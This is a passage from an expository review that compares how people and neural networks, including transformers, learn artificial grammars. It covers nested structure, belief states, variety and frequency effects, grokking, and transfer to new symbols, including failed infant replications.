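Most of these networks trained on far more strings than any human participant studies. In *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior*, Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2020) gave people and networks about the same amount of practice. Their 56 participants judged 480 strings as correct or incorrect, with feedback after each, and their networks trained once on 500 strings. Some networks were recurrent and received the letters one at a time, while the others were feedforward, meaning they received the whole string at once and had no copied state.

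Two of the four grammars were finite-state: grammar A, with four letters, and the more complex grammar B, with five. The third was context-free, a class that can produce nested pairs. The second half of each of its strings mirrored the first, with each letter replaced by its partner, so PPN was followed by HTT. The fourth was context-sensitive, a still more powerful class, and kept the partners in their original order, so PPN was followed by TTH. In general, checking mirrored strings of any length requires memory that can grow with the string, which finite-state grammars lack.

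People performed above chance on all four grammars. The recurrent networks came closer to human performance than the feedforward ones on every grammar except B, where the experimenters found no difference between people and either type of network. To find out why B was different, they tested the networks, but not people, on eight more finite-state grammars. The recurrent networks always did better than the feedforward ones, but their advantage shrank as the grammars became more complex. On two further grammars designed to be extremes of complexity, the advantage was 11 percentage points for the simplest and 1 point for the most complex.

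Alamia and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks are a better model of explicit learning and feedforward networks a better model of implicit learning, because participants reported more about grammar A than about grammar B. Comparing two grammars gives only weak evidence for this. The researchers also selected the networks whose final scores were closest to the human ones, so the similarity in final scores is not independent evidence. However, the learning curves and the effects of string length also favored the recurrent networks. Because the networks learned from right and wrong answers, the experiment tests network design rather than next-symbol prediction. Researchers have since repeated the task with language models.

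### Nested structure in people

The mirrored strings are a simplified version of a pattern common in language. In "The dog that chased the cat that was hiding barked", a reader has to connect "barked" to "dog" across two relative clauses, one inside the other. Rohrmeier, Fu and Dienes (2012), in *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, tested whether people can pick up such relations without trying. They invented four small languages from meaningless syllables, such as *piu* and *wao*, grouped into classes that behaved like nouns, verbs and a relative pronoun. Eighty students in Beijing listened to 168 sentences while counting the words, and 81 control participants heard scrambled sentences instead.

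Participants then heard pairs of sentences and chose the one that sounded familiar. When the illegal sentence broke a relation that spanned an embedded clause, trained participants chose correctly 65 percent of the time and controls 53 percent. The trained participants did as well on new sentence patterns as on those from training. But they were not reliably better than controls at detecting errors in the innermost of three layers.

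The effect remained after the researchers controlled for familiar pairs and triples and for patterns of repetition. It also remained in a separate analysis that controlled for words, or classes of words, that occur together a fixed distance apart. They could not include all these factors in one analysis, so some combination of them might still explain the scores. Rohrmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show that people analyzed the sentences recursively. Each language had only 18 sentence patterns, which a clumsy finite-state grammar could list. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn distant relations between classes of words, but weaker evidence that they learn nesting itself.

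### Nested structure in language models

Recurrent networks can also learn some nested structure. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) reports that a network trained on sentences with relative clauses inside relative clauses developed hidden patterns that reflected the grammatical relations. Most current language models are transformers. For each token, every layer of a transformer mixes in information from all the earlier tokens in the input, a step called attention, rather than depending on a single copied state. In this respect, a transformer is more like the memory buffer, but with room for thousands of tokens.

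*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews tests of whether transformers make verbs agree with the right nouns. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested versions of two early models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The models were nearly perfect on sentences like "The keys that the man holds are for his car", but they scored below chance when a short phrase separated the inner subject from its verb, as in "the man near the cabinet holds". People generally do better on such sentences.

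Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that the human participants had received instructions and the models had not. With two example sentences in the prompt, the 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-weight version did better than people on almost all the structures. The earlier failure therefore did not show that transformers in general cannot handle nested agreement. Lappin attributes the models' advantage partly to memory, because people find it hard to keep a distant subject in mind while a transformer still has access to it.

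Researchers have also compared rules that depend on grammatical structure with rules that depend on word position. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) gave six models ten labeled examples of a grammar and asked whether a new sentence was correct. Some grammars were ordinary English, Italian or Japanese constructions. Others used rules found in no human language, such as inserting "doesn't" as the fifth word ("a woman reads a doesn't chapter"). In English and Italian, the models were more accurate on the ordinary constructions.

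The researchers then located the 1 percent of internal units with the most influence on each kind of judgment. Two ordinary constructions shared many more of these units than an ordinary construction and a positional rule did. In most of the models, disabling the units for one kind of grammar mainly reduced accuracy on that kind. The pattern was weaker in Japanese, and neither Llama 2 nor the smallest model showed it clearly.

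Ordinary constructions are also much more common in training text, so the researchers repeated the tests with invented words instead of English ones. The difference in accuracy shrank, but many of the same units were still involved, which suggests that they respond to more than familiar vocabulary. However, every illegal version of an ordinary construction had its last two words swapped, as in "a woman reads chapter a", so a model could reject it for its unusual ending without analyzing the sentence. This makes the accuracy scores poor evidence of sensitivity to hierarchy.

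### Looking for states inside transformers

A transformer has no single internal state to carry forward, so it is less obvious that it would track the states of a grammar. It also faces a complication that the small grammar mostly avoids, which is that the symbols so far may not settle what the state is. The best a predictor can then do is to keep a probability for each possible state, known as a belief state, and update it with every symbol:

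new belief in *s*′ ∝ sum over *s* of (old belief in *s*) × (probability that *s* produces the symbol and leads to *s*′)

Suppose the first letter of a string from the small grammar is smudged, and that every arrow leaving a state is equally likely. The grammar is then equally likely to be in state 2 or state 3. The next letter is P, which leaves the grammar in state 2 if it was there, or moves it from state 3 to state 4. It is now equally likely to be in state 2 or state 4, so the next letter will be S with probability one half, and P or X with probability one quarter each. If that letter is X, the grammar must have been in state 2 and is now certainly in state 4.

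In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues looked for belief states in small transformers. They trained a transformer only on the symbols produced by a process with three hidden states. The symbols never fully reveal the current state, so a belief consists of three probabilities, one for each state. Each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and all the possible beliefs together form a fractal. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the transformer's internal activity to the triangle, and the same fractal appeared.

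They also found belief states in a second process, where different beliefs sometimes lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. A network that represented only its next prediction would merge those beliefs. The transformer represented them separately, with the information spread over several layers, which makes sense if the transformer needs the distinction for later predictions. However, both processes were tiny, and finding information in a network does not prove that the network uses it.

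Transformers can also produce the right states without working through them one at a time. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied finite automata, which move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. Each symbol acts as a rule for changing the state. In the small grammar, for example, P leaves state 2 unchanged and changes state 3 to state 4. A network can combine the rules for neighboring symbols in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and repeat until one rule covers the whole sequence. For 1,000 symbols, this takes about 10 rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that shallow transformers can reproduce any finite automaton in roughly this way.

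They also found that training produces shortcuts, which can be fragile. One task was to judge whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. An automaton with two states can do this for strings of any length. A transformer can instead count the 1s and then classify the total as odd or even, which works only for totals like those in training. The trained transformers were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of strings but failed on longer ones and on strings with an unusual number of 1s.

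### Good predictions from a wrong map

A model can also predict well without having the right states. If every string in the grammar whose last letter repeats its first had 20 letters, a model that did not retain the first letter could still make a legal prediction for each of the first 19. It would get the last letter right half the time, so it would score 97.5 percent despite missing the only distant relation in the grammar.

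Keyon Vafa and colleagues designed stricter tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They started from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that two openings lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. In the small grammar, TP and TPP both lead to state 2, so a model with the right states should accept the same continuations after either. T and V lead to different states. P and X are both legal after each, so telling the two states apart takes a longer continuation, such as XS, which is legal only after T, or PS, which is legal only after V. One of their tests checks whether a model treats openings that lead to the same state alike, and another checks whether it finds the continuations that distinguish openings that lead to different states.

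The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York, where the true states are intersections. A model trained on shortest routes proposed a legal next turn almost every time, and a probe of its internal activity could identify the current intersection about 90 percent of the time. But when different route openings led to the same state, the model treated them alike in only about 10 percent of cases. The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the model's routes and found streets that do not exist, some of which would have to pass over others. When they forced detours on 1 percent of turns, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly all to about two thirds.

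The probe result is a reason for caution about the kind of evidence Shai and colleagues collected, because a network can contain information about the current state without using it consistently. The training data also seem to matter. Shortest routes are a narrow sample of the ways to cross a city, and many false maps are compatible with them. A model trained on random routes distinguished different intersections almost perfectly and handled detours much better, but it still treated equivalent openings alike only about half the time.

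In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues examined what models carry over to a new task. They trained a transformer to predict simulated planetary orbits, which it did accurately, and then fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets. Its force predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and they implied different laws for different samples of data. Models trained on the board game Othello tended to treat different positions as alike if the same next moves were legal in both, much as a learner of the small grammar might confuse the states after T and V.

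## How variety, frequency and memory push a learner from surface to structure

The taxi models learned more from random routes than from shortest ones, and what people learn also depends on the examples they see. People can miss a rule in one set of strings and pick it up when the strings are more varied or when certain words recur more often. Some researchers have proposed that a poor memory helps too, because a learner who cannot store the examples has to find what they have in common.

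### A link that people notice when the middle varies

*Variability and Detection of Invariant Structure* (Rebecca Gómez, 2002) used an invented language of three-word strings, such as *pel kicey jic*. The first word determined the last, whatever came between them, much as "is" predicts "-ing" in "is cooking" and "is building". Adults heard strings with 2, 6, 12 or 24 different middle words, and 18-month-olds heard strings with 3, 12 or 24. Both groups learned the link between the first and last words only when there were 24 middle words.

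Memorization would predict the opposite. Later versions of the experiment played each participant 432 strings built on three pairs of first and last words, which works out as follows:

| Middle words | Different strings | Times each string occurs | Chance of each middle word, given the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 144 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 72 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 36 | 12 | 0.08 |
| 24 | 72 | 6 | 0.04 |

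In every row, the first word predicts the last with certainty. The middle word doesn't help predict the last, because it occurs equally often with all three endings. With two middle words, a participant could pass the test by remembering six strings, but the adults in Gómez's study failed in that condition and succeeded with 72 strings.

Gómez proposes that learners look for whatever is most predictable. With few middle words, neighboring pairs are regular enough to hold people's attention, although they are useless for predicting the ending. With 24 middle words, those pairs become so unreliable that the link between the outer words stands out. But the two kinds of relation do not always compete. The review *Non‐adjacent Dependency Learning in Humans and Other Animals* cites experiments in which some people learned both at once.

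A single middle word is a problem for this explanation, because the first word then completely predicts the middle one. Onnis, Monaghan and colleagues (2004), in *Variability is the spice of learning*, found that adults did better with one middle word or with 24 than with two. Half the test strings contained a middle word that participants had never heard, so they could not have passed the whole test by recognizing old strings. Onnis and colleagues suggest that people notice the contrast between what changes and what stays the same, and that either the middle or the outer words can be the part that stays the same. They tested only 12 people per condition.

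Sébastien Pacton and Pierre Perruchet offered a simpler account in *An attention based associative account of adjacent and nonadjacent dependency learning*. They argued that people learn a relation between two items whenever they attend to both together, whether or not the items are adjacent. In their experiments with digits, participants learned whichever relation the task made them attend to, adjacent or nonadjacent, and showed little sign of learning the other. On this view, a varied middle helps because it draws attention to the outer words, and anything else that did so would work as well.

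The evidence for the effect of variety is weaker than its reputation suggests. Hsu, Tomblin and Christiansen (2014), in *Impaired statistical learning of non-adjacent dependencies in adolescents with specific language impairment*, repeated the experiment with 60 adolescents whose language was typical for their age. Their acceptance rates work out to about 58 percent correct with two middle words, 57 with 12 and 65 with 24. The scores with two and with 24 were reliably above chance, but learning did not differ reliably between the conditions in the overall analysis.

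Results from infants are also mixed. Dutch 18-month-olds have shown the same preference as Gómez's infants, but *Difficulties in Nonadjacent Dependency Learning in French-Learning Toddlers* (Bodard, Nazzi and colleagues, 2025) found no overall effect at 18 or 27 months, even with 24 middle words. *Learning and generalizing non-adjacent dependencies in 18-month-olds* (Grama and Wijnen, 2018) used 24 middle words in training and three new ones in the test. The infants showed no sign of applying the specific links to the new strings. Variety may therefore help infants detect a link without helping them generalize it.

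Variety seems to matter well beyond these strings. In *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022) conclude from work in many fields that varied examples usually slow learning at first but make later performance more general. But adding just any variety is not enough. In the meta-analysis by Trotter and colleagues, vocabulary size did not explain why some artificial-language studies of adults found stronger learning than others. In Gómez's language, the variety was in the one position irrelevant to the rule.

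### Frequent markers

Languages have a few very frequent words and endings, such as "the" and "-ing", and many rarer nouns and verbs. In 1988, Virginia Valian and Seana Coulson tested whether the frequent words help people learn which other words belong together. Ma and Xu (2025), who later ran the experiment on language models, describe it in *Implicit In-Context Learning*. Each sentence had two phrases, and each phrase was a marker followed by a content word. The content words were divided into two classes, and each marker appeared with only one class.

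The high-frequency version had two markers and 12 content words, so each marker occurred six times as often as each content word. The low-frequency version had four markers and six content words, for a ratio of 1.5. Both versions allowed 12 pairs of marker and content word, so a learner who only memorized the pairs would find the two versions equally hard.

People learned the order of markers and content words almost perfectly in both versions, but they had more trouble learning which markers went with which words. The high-frequency group improved at this over four rounds of testing without feedback, while the low-frequency group continued to struggle.

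The versions differed in consistency as well as frequency, however. Each content word always had the same marker in the high-frequency version, but could have either of two in the low-frequency version. The high-frequency group may have benefited from this consistency. The study was also small, with only ten people in each group.

*Mark My Words* (Frost, Monaghan and Christiansen, 2019) looked for a similar benefit in continuous speech. Adults picked out the words equally well whether or not the speech contained markers. They then learned the words as names for objects and actions. Among people who had heard the markers, early learning was better when the words that went with one marker named objects and those that went with the other named actions than when each marker went with both kinds. The markers had evidently led people to group the words before they learned what the words meant.

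### How many exceptions a rule can survive

A learner also has to decide how far to extend a pattern. English-speaking children extend "-ed" to new verbs, and sometimes say "goed", but they almost never extend the pattern of "sing" and "sang". The linguist Charles Yang, in *A User’s Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, proposes an exact limit. A rule that could apply to *N* words is productive, meaning that learners apply it to new words, only if the number of exceptions *e* satisfies

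*e* ≤ *N* / ln *N*

The limit comes from comparing two ways of finding a word's form. A speaker with no rule searches a list of all *N* words, starting with the most frequent. A speaker with a rule searches a list of the exceptions and applies the rule if the word isn't there, so they must check all *e* exceptions before producing any regular word. Yang assumes word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The average search of the full list then takes *N* / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*) steps, or roughly *N* / ln *N*.

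For nine nouns, 9 / ln 9 is 4.096, so a rule can have four exceptions but not five or six. Calculating the average search times directly gives the same answer. Searching the full list takes 3.18 steps, compared with 3.08 for a rule with four exceptions and 3.63 for a rule with six. With four exceptions the rule saves only about 3 percent, so the principle requires learners to respond sharply to a very small difference in efficiency.

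Schuler, Yang and Newport tested this case in *Testing the Tolerance Principle* with 15 children aged five to eight and 20 adults. Participants learned nine invented nouns and their plurals. In one condition, five nouns took the ending *ka* and four were exceptions with other endings. In the other, three took *ka* and six were exceptions. Participants then formed plurals of nouns they had not heard before.

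| | Four exceptions | Six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Children's use of *ka* on new nouns | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| Adults' use of *ka* on new nouns | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Share of plural sentences heard with *ka* | 75.0% | 58.3% |

The nouns that took *ka* were the most frequent, so children with six exceptions heard *ka* in most plural sentences. They still rarely used it, and they seem to have responded to how many different nouns followed the pattern. Adults' use of *ka* did not differ reliably between conditions and stayed fairly close to how often they had heard it. Schuler and colleagues suggest that adults may keep track of frequencies only when there are few items to remember.

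The children's results fit the tolerance principle well, but they also fit a simpler majority rule. Five nouns out of nine is a majority and three is not, so children who extended whatever most nouns did would have behaved in the same way. The two rules give different predictions for larger classes. Among 100 nouns, the tolerance principle allows only 21 exceptions, so children would not extend a pattern that covered 70 of them, although they would under a majority rule. Yang's best-known example from English also fits both rules. In a sample of speech to children, 127 of the 1,022 past-tense verbs were irregular, which is under the limit of 147 but also leaves "-ed" with a large majority.

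Another objection, which Hans-Olav Enger raised in 2022, is that productivity depends on more than the number of words. He argued this partly because some endings are productive even though only a minority of nouns take them. Yang (2023) replied that the principle was always meant to work alongside other parts of the grammar. A learner might, for instance, divide nouns by gender or sound and find a productive rule within one group. Allowing such groups makes the principle more realistic but harder to refute, because choosing a different group changes *N* and can reverse the prediction.

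### Whether forgetting helps

Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that children learn languages better than adults partly because they remember less. A child who retains only pieces of a sentence has fewer combinations to consider and may find it easier to work out what each piece does. An adult may store the whole phrase and never analyze its parts.

In 1993 Elman found some support for the idea that limited early memory helps learning. He trained a simple recurrent network on a language with relative clauses, and it failed when it started with the full language and unrestricted memory. It succeeded when he erased its memory of earlier words every few words at first, then gradually let it keep more. But in 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that such networks did as well or better without the early restriction. These networks learn patterns among nearby words first anyway, so an artificial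 limit may add nothing.

Evidence from people is no clearer. Frank and Gibson, in *Overcoming memory limitations in rule learning*, argue that people who fail to learn an abstract pattern in an experiment may be capable of learning it but have run out of memory. Conway (2020), in *How does the brain learn environmental structure?*, concludes that learning relations between distant items requires attention and working memory. The study by Hsu and colleagues also included 60 adolescents with a language impairment, who had lower average scores on a working-memory test. They showed no reliable learning at any level of variety. Their impairment may explain this, but having a weaker memory clearly did not enable them to learn.

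Language models are an extreme case of the opposite condition. Oh and Linzen's *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) points out that an English-speaking child hears at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models can also store a passage after only a few exposures, and their access to earlier words in a prompt does not fade with time. When a long passage repeats, models predict the repeated words with near certainty, unlike people.

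Up to a point, models that predict text better also predict people's reading times better. Beyond that point the relationship reverses, and Oh and Linzen attribute this largely to the models' memory. Reducing a model's access to earlier words often improves its predictions of reading times, but this does not show that forgetting helps a model learn structure.

Abishek Thamma and Micha Heilbron tested how fading memory affects learning in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction in transformer language models* (2025). They trained transformers on a child-sized amount of text, with and without a memory that fades. The fading memory improved both general prediction and scores on grammar tests, which gives Newport's idea some support in transformers. Unexpectedly, it also made the models worse at predicting reading times, so the effects of forgetting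 on learning and on reading time prediction need to be tested separately.

### When networks stop memorizing

The closest match between people and networks on the effect of variety comes from studies of Gómez's artificial language. In *Implicit learning of non-adjacent dependencies* (2015), Luca Onnis, Arnaud Destrebecqz and colleagues trained five kinds of network on this language, varying the number of middle words. The simple recurrent network matched the human results best, including people's success when there was only one middle word. People and networks learned the same material, so their results can be compared directly. Most of the evidence from transformers comes from quite different tasks.

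In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Allan Raventós and colleagues found a threshold of variety. They trained a transformer to predict the next output in lists of inputs and outputs, where each list followed one hidden linear formula plus some noise. The transformer can either store the training formulas and work out which one fits the list, or estimate a formula from the list itself. Only the second method works for a new formula.

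The researchers varied the number of training formulas from a handful to about a million while keeping the total amount of training the same. With few formulas, the transformer behaved as if it had stored them all, and it failed on new ones. Above a threshold of between about 16,000 and 33,000 formulas in their main setup, it came close to the best possible performance on new formulas. It generalized by fitting its training data imperfectly, since storing the exact set would still have given slightly better predictions during training.

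As in Gómez's study, more variety favored the general solution. But people also learned with a single middle word, and nobody has given people the formula task to see whether they have a similar threshold. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) gives a reason for caution about all such comparisons. Developers have tried many network designs and kept the ones that scored well, so a surviving design may generalize as people do because of that selection, which would make the resemblance weak evidence about how people learn.

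The frequency of items also affects what a transformer learns. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. A transformer could store each character's label in its weights or find the label in the examples in its prompt. It learned to use the prompt when the same character tended to occur several times in one sequence, when there were many different characters, and when each character's images varied. Usually, as one strategy grew stronger, the other weakened. Transformers kept both when a few characters were common and most were rare, roughly following Zipf's law, as word frequencies do.

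Schuler's nouns also had this kind of distribution, but she and her colleagues didn't compare it with an even one, so their experiment can't show whether it helps people in the same way. A transformer may also stop using the prompt as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Aaditya Singh and colleagues continued such training for much longer, and the transformers often went back to relying on stored labels.

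Longer training can also have the opposite effect. In *Grokking* (2022), the paper that named the phenomenon, Alethea Power and colleagues reported a long delay between memorizing and generalizing. They trained small transformers on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. On one task, a network trained on half of the possible problems solved almost all of those within 1,000 training steps, but it took nearly a million steps to do as well on the other half. The delay grew rapidly when the network had fewer problems to learn from.

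The change is less sudden than the rise in scores. Neel Nanda and colleagues traced a similar network's internal calculations in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network developed a general method gradually, while it still scored poorly on new problems. Its scores rose sharply only as it lost its memorized answers, under a training penalty on large weights.

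In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Vikrant Varma and colleagues explain the change from memorizing to generalizing by comparing the efficiency of the two methods, much as Yang does. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, while a general method needs weights of the same size however many examples it covers. Training penalizes large weights, so above a critical number of examples it favors the general method. When the researchers took a network that had generalized and trained it further on far fewer examples, it went back to memorizing. However, Yang measures efficiency by the time a speaker takes to search a list, and no experiment connects that time to the size of a network's weights.

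No equivalent of this long delay is known in people. Learning was gradual in Cleeremans and McClelland's lengthy reaction-time experiment, for instance. To test for delayed generalization in people, researchers would have to have participants keep practicing the same items long after mastering them.

Delayed generalization does occur when networks learn rules of English. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Shikhar Murty and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. Given "The dog that can bark has eaten," the first rule produces "Can the dog that bark has eaten?" while the second produces the correct "Has the dog that can bark eaten?" The transformers came to prefer the second rule on such sentences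 long after their scores on familiar kinds of sentences had stopped improving. Ending training when those scores levelled off would have produced a model that used the wrong rule.

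## Transfer to new symbols in people and small networks

The transformers that learned to form questions worked only with familiar words, so they never had to apply the rule to symbols missing from their training. Transfer tests require this by keeping the grammar the same while changing all the symbols or moving the strings from one sense to another. When TPPXS from the small grammar becomes MKKBF, knowing that TP and PX are common pairs doesn't help in judging MK or KB.

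### Changing the letters

Arthur Reber reported in 1969 that people who have learned a finite-state grammar can still use that knowledge when the letters change, and Robert Mathews and colleagues found the same in 1989. Altmann, Dienes and Goode found in 1995 that people also did better than chance when they learned with letters and were tested with musical tones, or the reverse. Perruchet's 2008 review lists similar results for transfer between colors and color names, and between spoken and printed strings. Reber considered transfer decisive, arguing in 1993 that only abstract knowledge could carry over to a different kind of stimulus.

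People usually score lower with new symbols than with the original ones, and Berry and Dienes concluded in 1993 that knowledge from implicit learning tasks often fails to transfer at all. Perruchet sees the lower scores as a problem for the view that people learn rules, because a rule about positions in a string should work equally well with any letters. In 1992 Edward Smith and colleagues made equal accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar material the first of their eight criteria for rule use.

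The small grammar suggests that this criterion is too strict, because the person taking the test also has to work out which new letter replaced which old one. Someone could have learned the grammar perfectly and guessed that M stands for T, R for V and F for S, but still not know whether K or B stands for P.

| New string | If K is P and B is X | If K is X and B is P |
|---|---|---|
| MKKBF | TPPXS, legal | TXXPS, illegal |
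| RBBKF | VXXPS, legal | VPPXS, illegal |
| MBBKF | TXXPS, illegal | TPPXS, legal |
| RKKBF | VPPXS, illegal | VXXPS, legal |

Two of the four strings are legal on either reading, so this person could only guess. Reber's grammars are less symmetrical, and their test strings offer more clues to the mapping, such as which letters can open a string. Even so, lower scores could come from trouble with the mapping rather than ignorance of the rules. High scores are ambiguous too, because some features of a string stay the same under any mapping.

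### Passing the test without the grammar

When an experiment changes the medium, people sometimes already know how the old symbols map to the new ones. Anyone who has heard the letters V, X, M, T and R read aloud will recognize VXMTR in print, whether or not a grammar produced it. The same goes for colors and their names, or digits and number words. As Perruchet points out, transfer in these cases shows only that people store letters and colors in a form that does not depend on one sense. Changing from one set of letters to another, or from letters to tones, is a harder test because people don't already know the mapping.

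However, both changes leave the pattern of repetition intact. If 1 stands for the first symbol in a string, 2 for the next new symbol and so on, TPPXS and MKKBF are both 12234. A learner who remembers these patterns can ignore the mapping. In the small grammar, the two legal strings of any given length have the same pattern, so the learner has few patterns to remember. The illegal string TPXPS becomes MKBKF, or 12324, and the learner can reject it because no legal string returns to an earlier letter.

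A learner that judges strings only by their repetition patterns would accept the illegal string TXPS. In the new letters it becomes MBKF, which has the pattern 1234, the same as the legal string TPXS. The learner would also accept TXXPS, because it has the same pattern as TPPXS. Suppose half of a test's strings are legal, and half of the illegal ones have repetition patterns that no legal string has. The learner would accept all the legal strings and reject half of the illegal ones, for a score of 75 percent. That is higher than most people score even when the letters stay the same, yet the learner would know nothing about which letters can follow which.

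Perruchet concludes that adults need only notice repetitions to transfer what they learned to a new set of letters. In 2006 Anja Lotz and Annette Kinder found that people in these tests use repetitions of both neighboring and more distant symbols. Reber's claim is therefore partly right. People carry over something abstract, since a repetition pattern does not depend on particular letters, but what they carry over need not be the grammar.

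Lee Brooks and John Vokey proposed in 1991 that people might not store general patterns. A person could accept MKKBF because it reminds them of one training string, TPPXS, which has a doubled letter in the same place. This "abstract analogy" extends Brooks's earlier account of learning from whole examples, and would explain how someone could transfer to new letters without combining information from several strings. Lotz and Kinder looked for evidence of such analogies and found none.

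In 1996, Martin Redington and Nick Chater argued that the abstraction could take place during the test rather than in training. People might learn only fragments in the original letters, then work out how the new letters correspond to them when tested. Transfer would then show that people can find analogies when a task calls for it, rather than what they had learned from the training strings.

Some of this work during the test may be deliberate. Mathews and colleagues found better transfer when they told participants to look for rules during training. In 1993, Bruce Whittlesea and Michael Dorken found no transfer among participants who were not attending to the structure of the strings. In 1997, Rebecca Gómez found transfer only among participants with enough explicit knowledge of the rules. Transfer also typically fails in the serial reaction-time task, where nobody asks participants to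 use what they have learned.

In a review, Perruchet doubted that deliberate reasoning can explain every case of transfer, mainly because infants also seem to transfer patterns. But two large studies have since failed to reproduce the best-known infant result.

### Seven-month-olds and ABA patterns

In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable "sentences". Some infants heard an ABA pattern, as in *ga ti ga*, and others heard ABB, as in *ga ti ti*. The infants then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe*. Fifteen of the 16 infants listened longer to the pattern they had not heard in training, by about 40 percent on average. Transitional probabilities could not explain this, because none of the test syllables had occurred in training.

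Marcus and colleagues ran two more experiments to test other explanations. The consonants in the first experiment had followed a regular voicing pattern that infants could have learned instead, so the second experiment used syllables without that pattern. The third compared AAB with ABB, because infants could tell ABA from ABB just by noticing whether any syllable came twice in a row. Nearly every infant again listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern. The effects in the three experiments were very large for infant research, with Hedges' *g* of 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19.

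Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn algebra-like rules, which relate variables rather than particular syllables. James McClelland and David Plaut replied that an infant would only need to notice whether each syllable matched the one before. ABB would then be "different, same" and AAB would be "same, different". These are also repetition patterns, so the experiment could not show that infants learn any other kind of rule.

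LouAnn Gerken later found that generalization depends on the examples, as the research on variety would predict. Nine-month-olds who heard four ABA sentences with four different middle syllables recognized the pattern in new syllables, but those who heard four sentences that all had *di* in the middle did not. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022) report in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* that Gerken's pilot work with seven-month-olds failed to reproduce the original result.

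A 2019 meta-analysis by Rabagliati and colleagues, *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, found an average effect size of 0.25 across 91 studies, or around 0.4 for speech and other meaningful stimuli. Results varied widely, and in some studies infants preferred the familiar pattern. There were also signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

Geambașu and colleagues then repeated the second of the original experiments as closely as they could, using the original recordings and procedure with 96 seven-month-olds in four Dutch laboratories. The infants listened to both patterns for the same amount of time.

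A much larger study, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), found the same. After exclusions, it analyzed data from 650 infants aged five to twelve months, tested in 30 laboratories across 16 countries. The researchers recorded new syllables that infants from many language backgrounds could tell apart, and made sure both the consonants and the vowels followed the pattern. Several of the original sentences had used the same vowel throughout, which could have hidden the pattern.

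Infants did not listen longer to the unfamiliar pattern. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3 percent more listening for the unfamiliar pattern to 2 percent more for the familiar one. The original study found a difference of 40 percent. The researchers calculated that the data were about 30 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring attention made no detectable difference. One laboratory mistakenly played the training sentences for twice as long, and its infants showed no learning either.

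Only 19 infants closely matched the original participants in age, language and test procedure. They showed no effect, but results from so few infants are weak evidence by themselves. A later *Brief Report* on the stability of rule learning also found no evidence of learning in 86 of the infants, whom researchers tested twice, six months apart.

These results do not prove that infants cannot learn the patterns. Listening times measure a preference, and an infant might notice a pattern without preferring either version. If some infants prefer novelty and others prefer the familiar, the preferences could also cancel out in the average. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) observe in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that larger samples cannot fix every limitation of the methods. But the ability is clearly harder to demonstrate than the 1999 experiments implied, and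 infant transfer is no longer a strong reason to reject the deliberate-reasoning account of adult transfer.

### Why new symbols defeat a simple network

Marcus and colleagues also trained a simple recurrent network on the same sentences, and it failed to distinguish the patterns in new syllables. They argued that a whole class of networks would fail because such networks have no variables. The failed replications do not settle this argument, because adults can easily recognize *wo fe wo* as an instance of ABA, and a model of human learning still has to explain how they do it.

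The network has this difficulty because each symbol has its own input unit, and training changes the weights leading from a unit in proportion to that unit's value. If M never occurs in training, its input unit is always 0, and the weights leading from it keep their random starting values. Training does change the weights leading to M's output unit, but only to lower M's score, because M is never the correct next symbol. Learning to repeat a hundred syllables in the third position therefore doesn't help the network repeat a new one.

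A learner that uses variables avoids this problem. Marcus and colleagues proposed that a learner stores the three syllables as X, Y and Z and learns that X equals Z, a rule that applies to a new syllable as readily as to an old one. However, Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, point out that the proposal describes the rule without explaining how an infant would find it.

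The argument is strongest when each syllable has its own input unit. If the inputs represent features of sound instead, a new syllable can be a new combination of features that the network has already been trained on. Marcus and colleagues tried a version with six such features, and it also failed. In the same year Michiro Negishi reported success with a network that represented vowel height and place of articulation as continuous numbers. Marcus objected that a unit able to hold any value already acts like a variable. Alhama and Zuidema are not convinced, because a recurrent network transforms the value at the next step rather than just copying it.

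### Freezing the core

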